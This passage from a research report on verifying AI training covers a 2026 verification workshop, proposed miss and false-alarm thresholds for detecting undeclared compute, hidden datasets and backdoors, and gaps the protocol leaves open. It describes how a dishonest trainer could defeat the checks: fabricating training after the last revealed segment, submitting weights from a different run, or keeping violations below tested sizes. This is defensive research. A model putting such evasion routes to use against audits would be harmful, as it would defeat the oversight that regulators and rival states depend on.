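Some of the researchers who could do this work met in San Francisco on 17 May 2026, at a workshop on verifying AI development held by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety next to a major computer security conference. The programme, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), included two questions close to the experiments proposed here. One was how partial re-execution could give strong guarantees despite hardware noise and deliberate manipulation. The other was which benchmarks, datasets and organised attacks researchers need to evaluate verification methods.

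*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary of the workshop, lists the verification of training as a direction for future research. Much of the discussion there concerned deployed models, especially how to prove which version is running. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that recomputes a model's answers despite hardware noise. Other groups discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of compute used in training. According to the summary, many of the methods are not yet ready for use at scale.

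The organisers offered quick research grants after the workshop, and the summary lists Amodo, RAND and Lucid Computing as hiring people to build prototypes. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA could fund verification research, and that developers could volunteer for pilot programmes. A pilot with one developer would be enough for the forecast experiment.

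### Proposed acceptance criteria

The following thresholds are a proposal based on the likely consequences of errors in each use, not on a published standard. The numbers in brackets show how many error-free trials are needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than the threshold.

| Use | Violation to catch | Highest miss rate | Highest false-alarm rate per transcript |
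|---|---|---|---|
| Choose segments for retraining | The same as in the final check | 20% (14) | No fixed limit; depends on the retraining budget |
| Check total training compute | 10% more training than declared | 5% (59) | 1% (299) |
| Confirm safety training | 5% of the required data missing | 1% (299) | 5% (59) |
| Find a hidden dataset | The smallest amount that gives the forbidden ability | 1% (299) | 5% (59), if an investigation follows |
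| Rule out another model's weights as the start | Any undeclared starting model | 1% (299) | 1% (299) |
| Find a backdoor | The smallest poisoned set known to work | 1% (299) | 5% (59), if an investigation follows |
| Prove use of one copyrighted text | One text | No limit | 0.1% false attribution, guaranteed by a theorem |
| Verify an agreement between rival states | The amount set in the agreement | 5% (59) | 0.1% (2,995) |

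A 20% miss rate is acceptable for a test that only selects segments for retraining, if random repeats or other checks will probably catch the violations it misses. That rate is far too high when the test is the only safeguard. For rival states, the false-alarm limit is 0.1% because of the damage a wrong accusation could do. If a miss could be equally disastrous, the miss rate should also be limited to 0.1%.

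The 2023 tests don't meet the criteria for backdoors or a single copyrighted text. A canary planted in advance could meet the copyright criterion.

Two further conditions should apply to every final verdict except those on copyright claims, whose limit comes from a theorem. The protocol must have survived attacks by at least three independent teams, and the trials must include models trained with a recipe like that of the audited model. The choice of three teams is arbitrary, but one team could easily share a blind spot with the designers. A Verifier should also repeat the relevant experiments when developers adopt a new optimiser or architecture, or when someone publishes a new attack.

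### What complete success would leave unproved

If the defence passed all seven experiments, a Verifier would know its error rates for particular violations, recipes and hardware. The Verifier still couldn't assign a value to δ2, the miss rate in the formal requirement, because no number of trials can cover every feasible adversary.

*SciCheck* identifies two gaps that none of its 2,700 runs tested. If the Verifier reveals a fixed number of chosen segments as training proceeds, the trainer can fabricate everything after the last one. The protocol, as described, also doesn't require the segments to form a continuous run that ends in the submitted model, so a trainer could submit segments from one run and the weights from another. Nguyen and colleagues found both gaps by examining the rules, and they propose ways to close them.

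Successful experiments would also not show that the tests can detect violations smaller than the smallest size tested, and a Prover could keep its violations just below that size in each of several models. The forecast could be right for two large models and wrong for a third trained with a new method. A Verifier also could not learn from any of these experiments whether the Prover had trained another model elsewhere.
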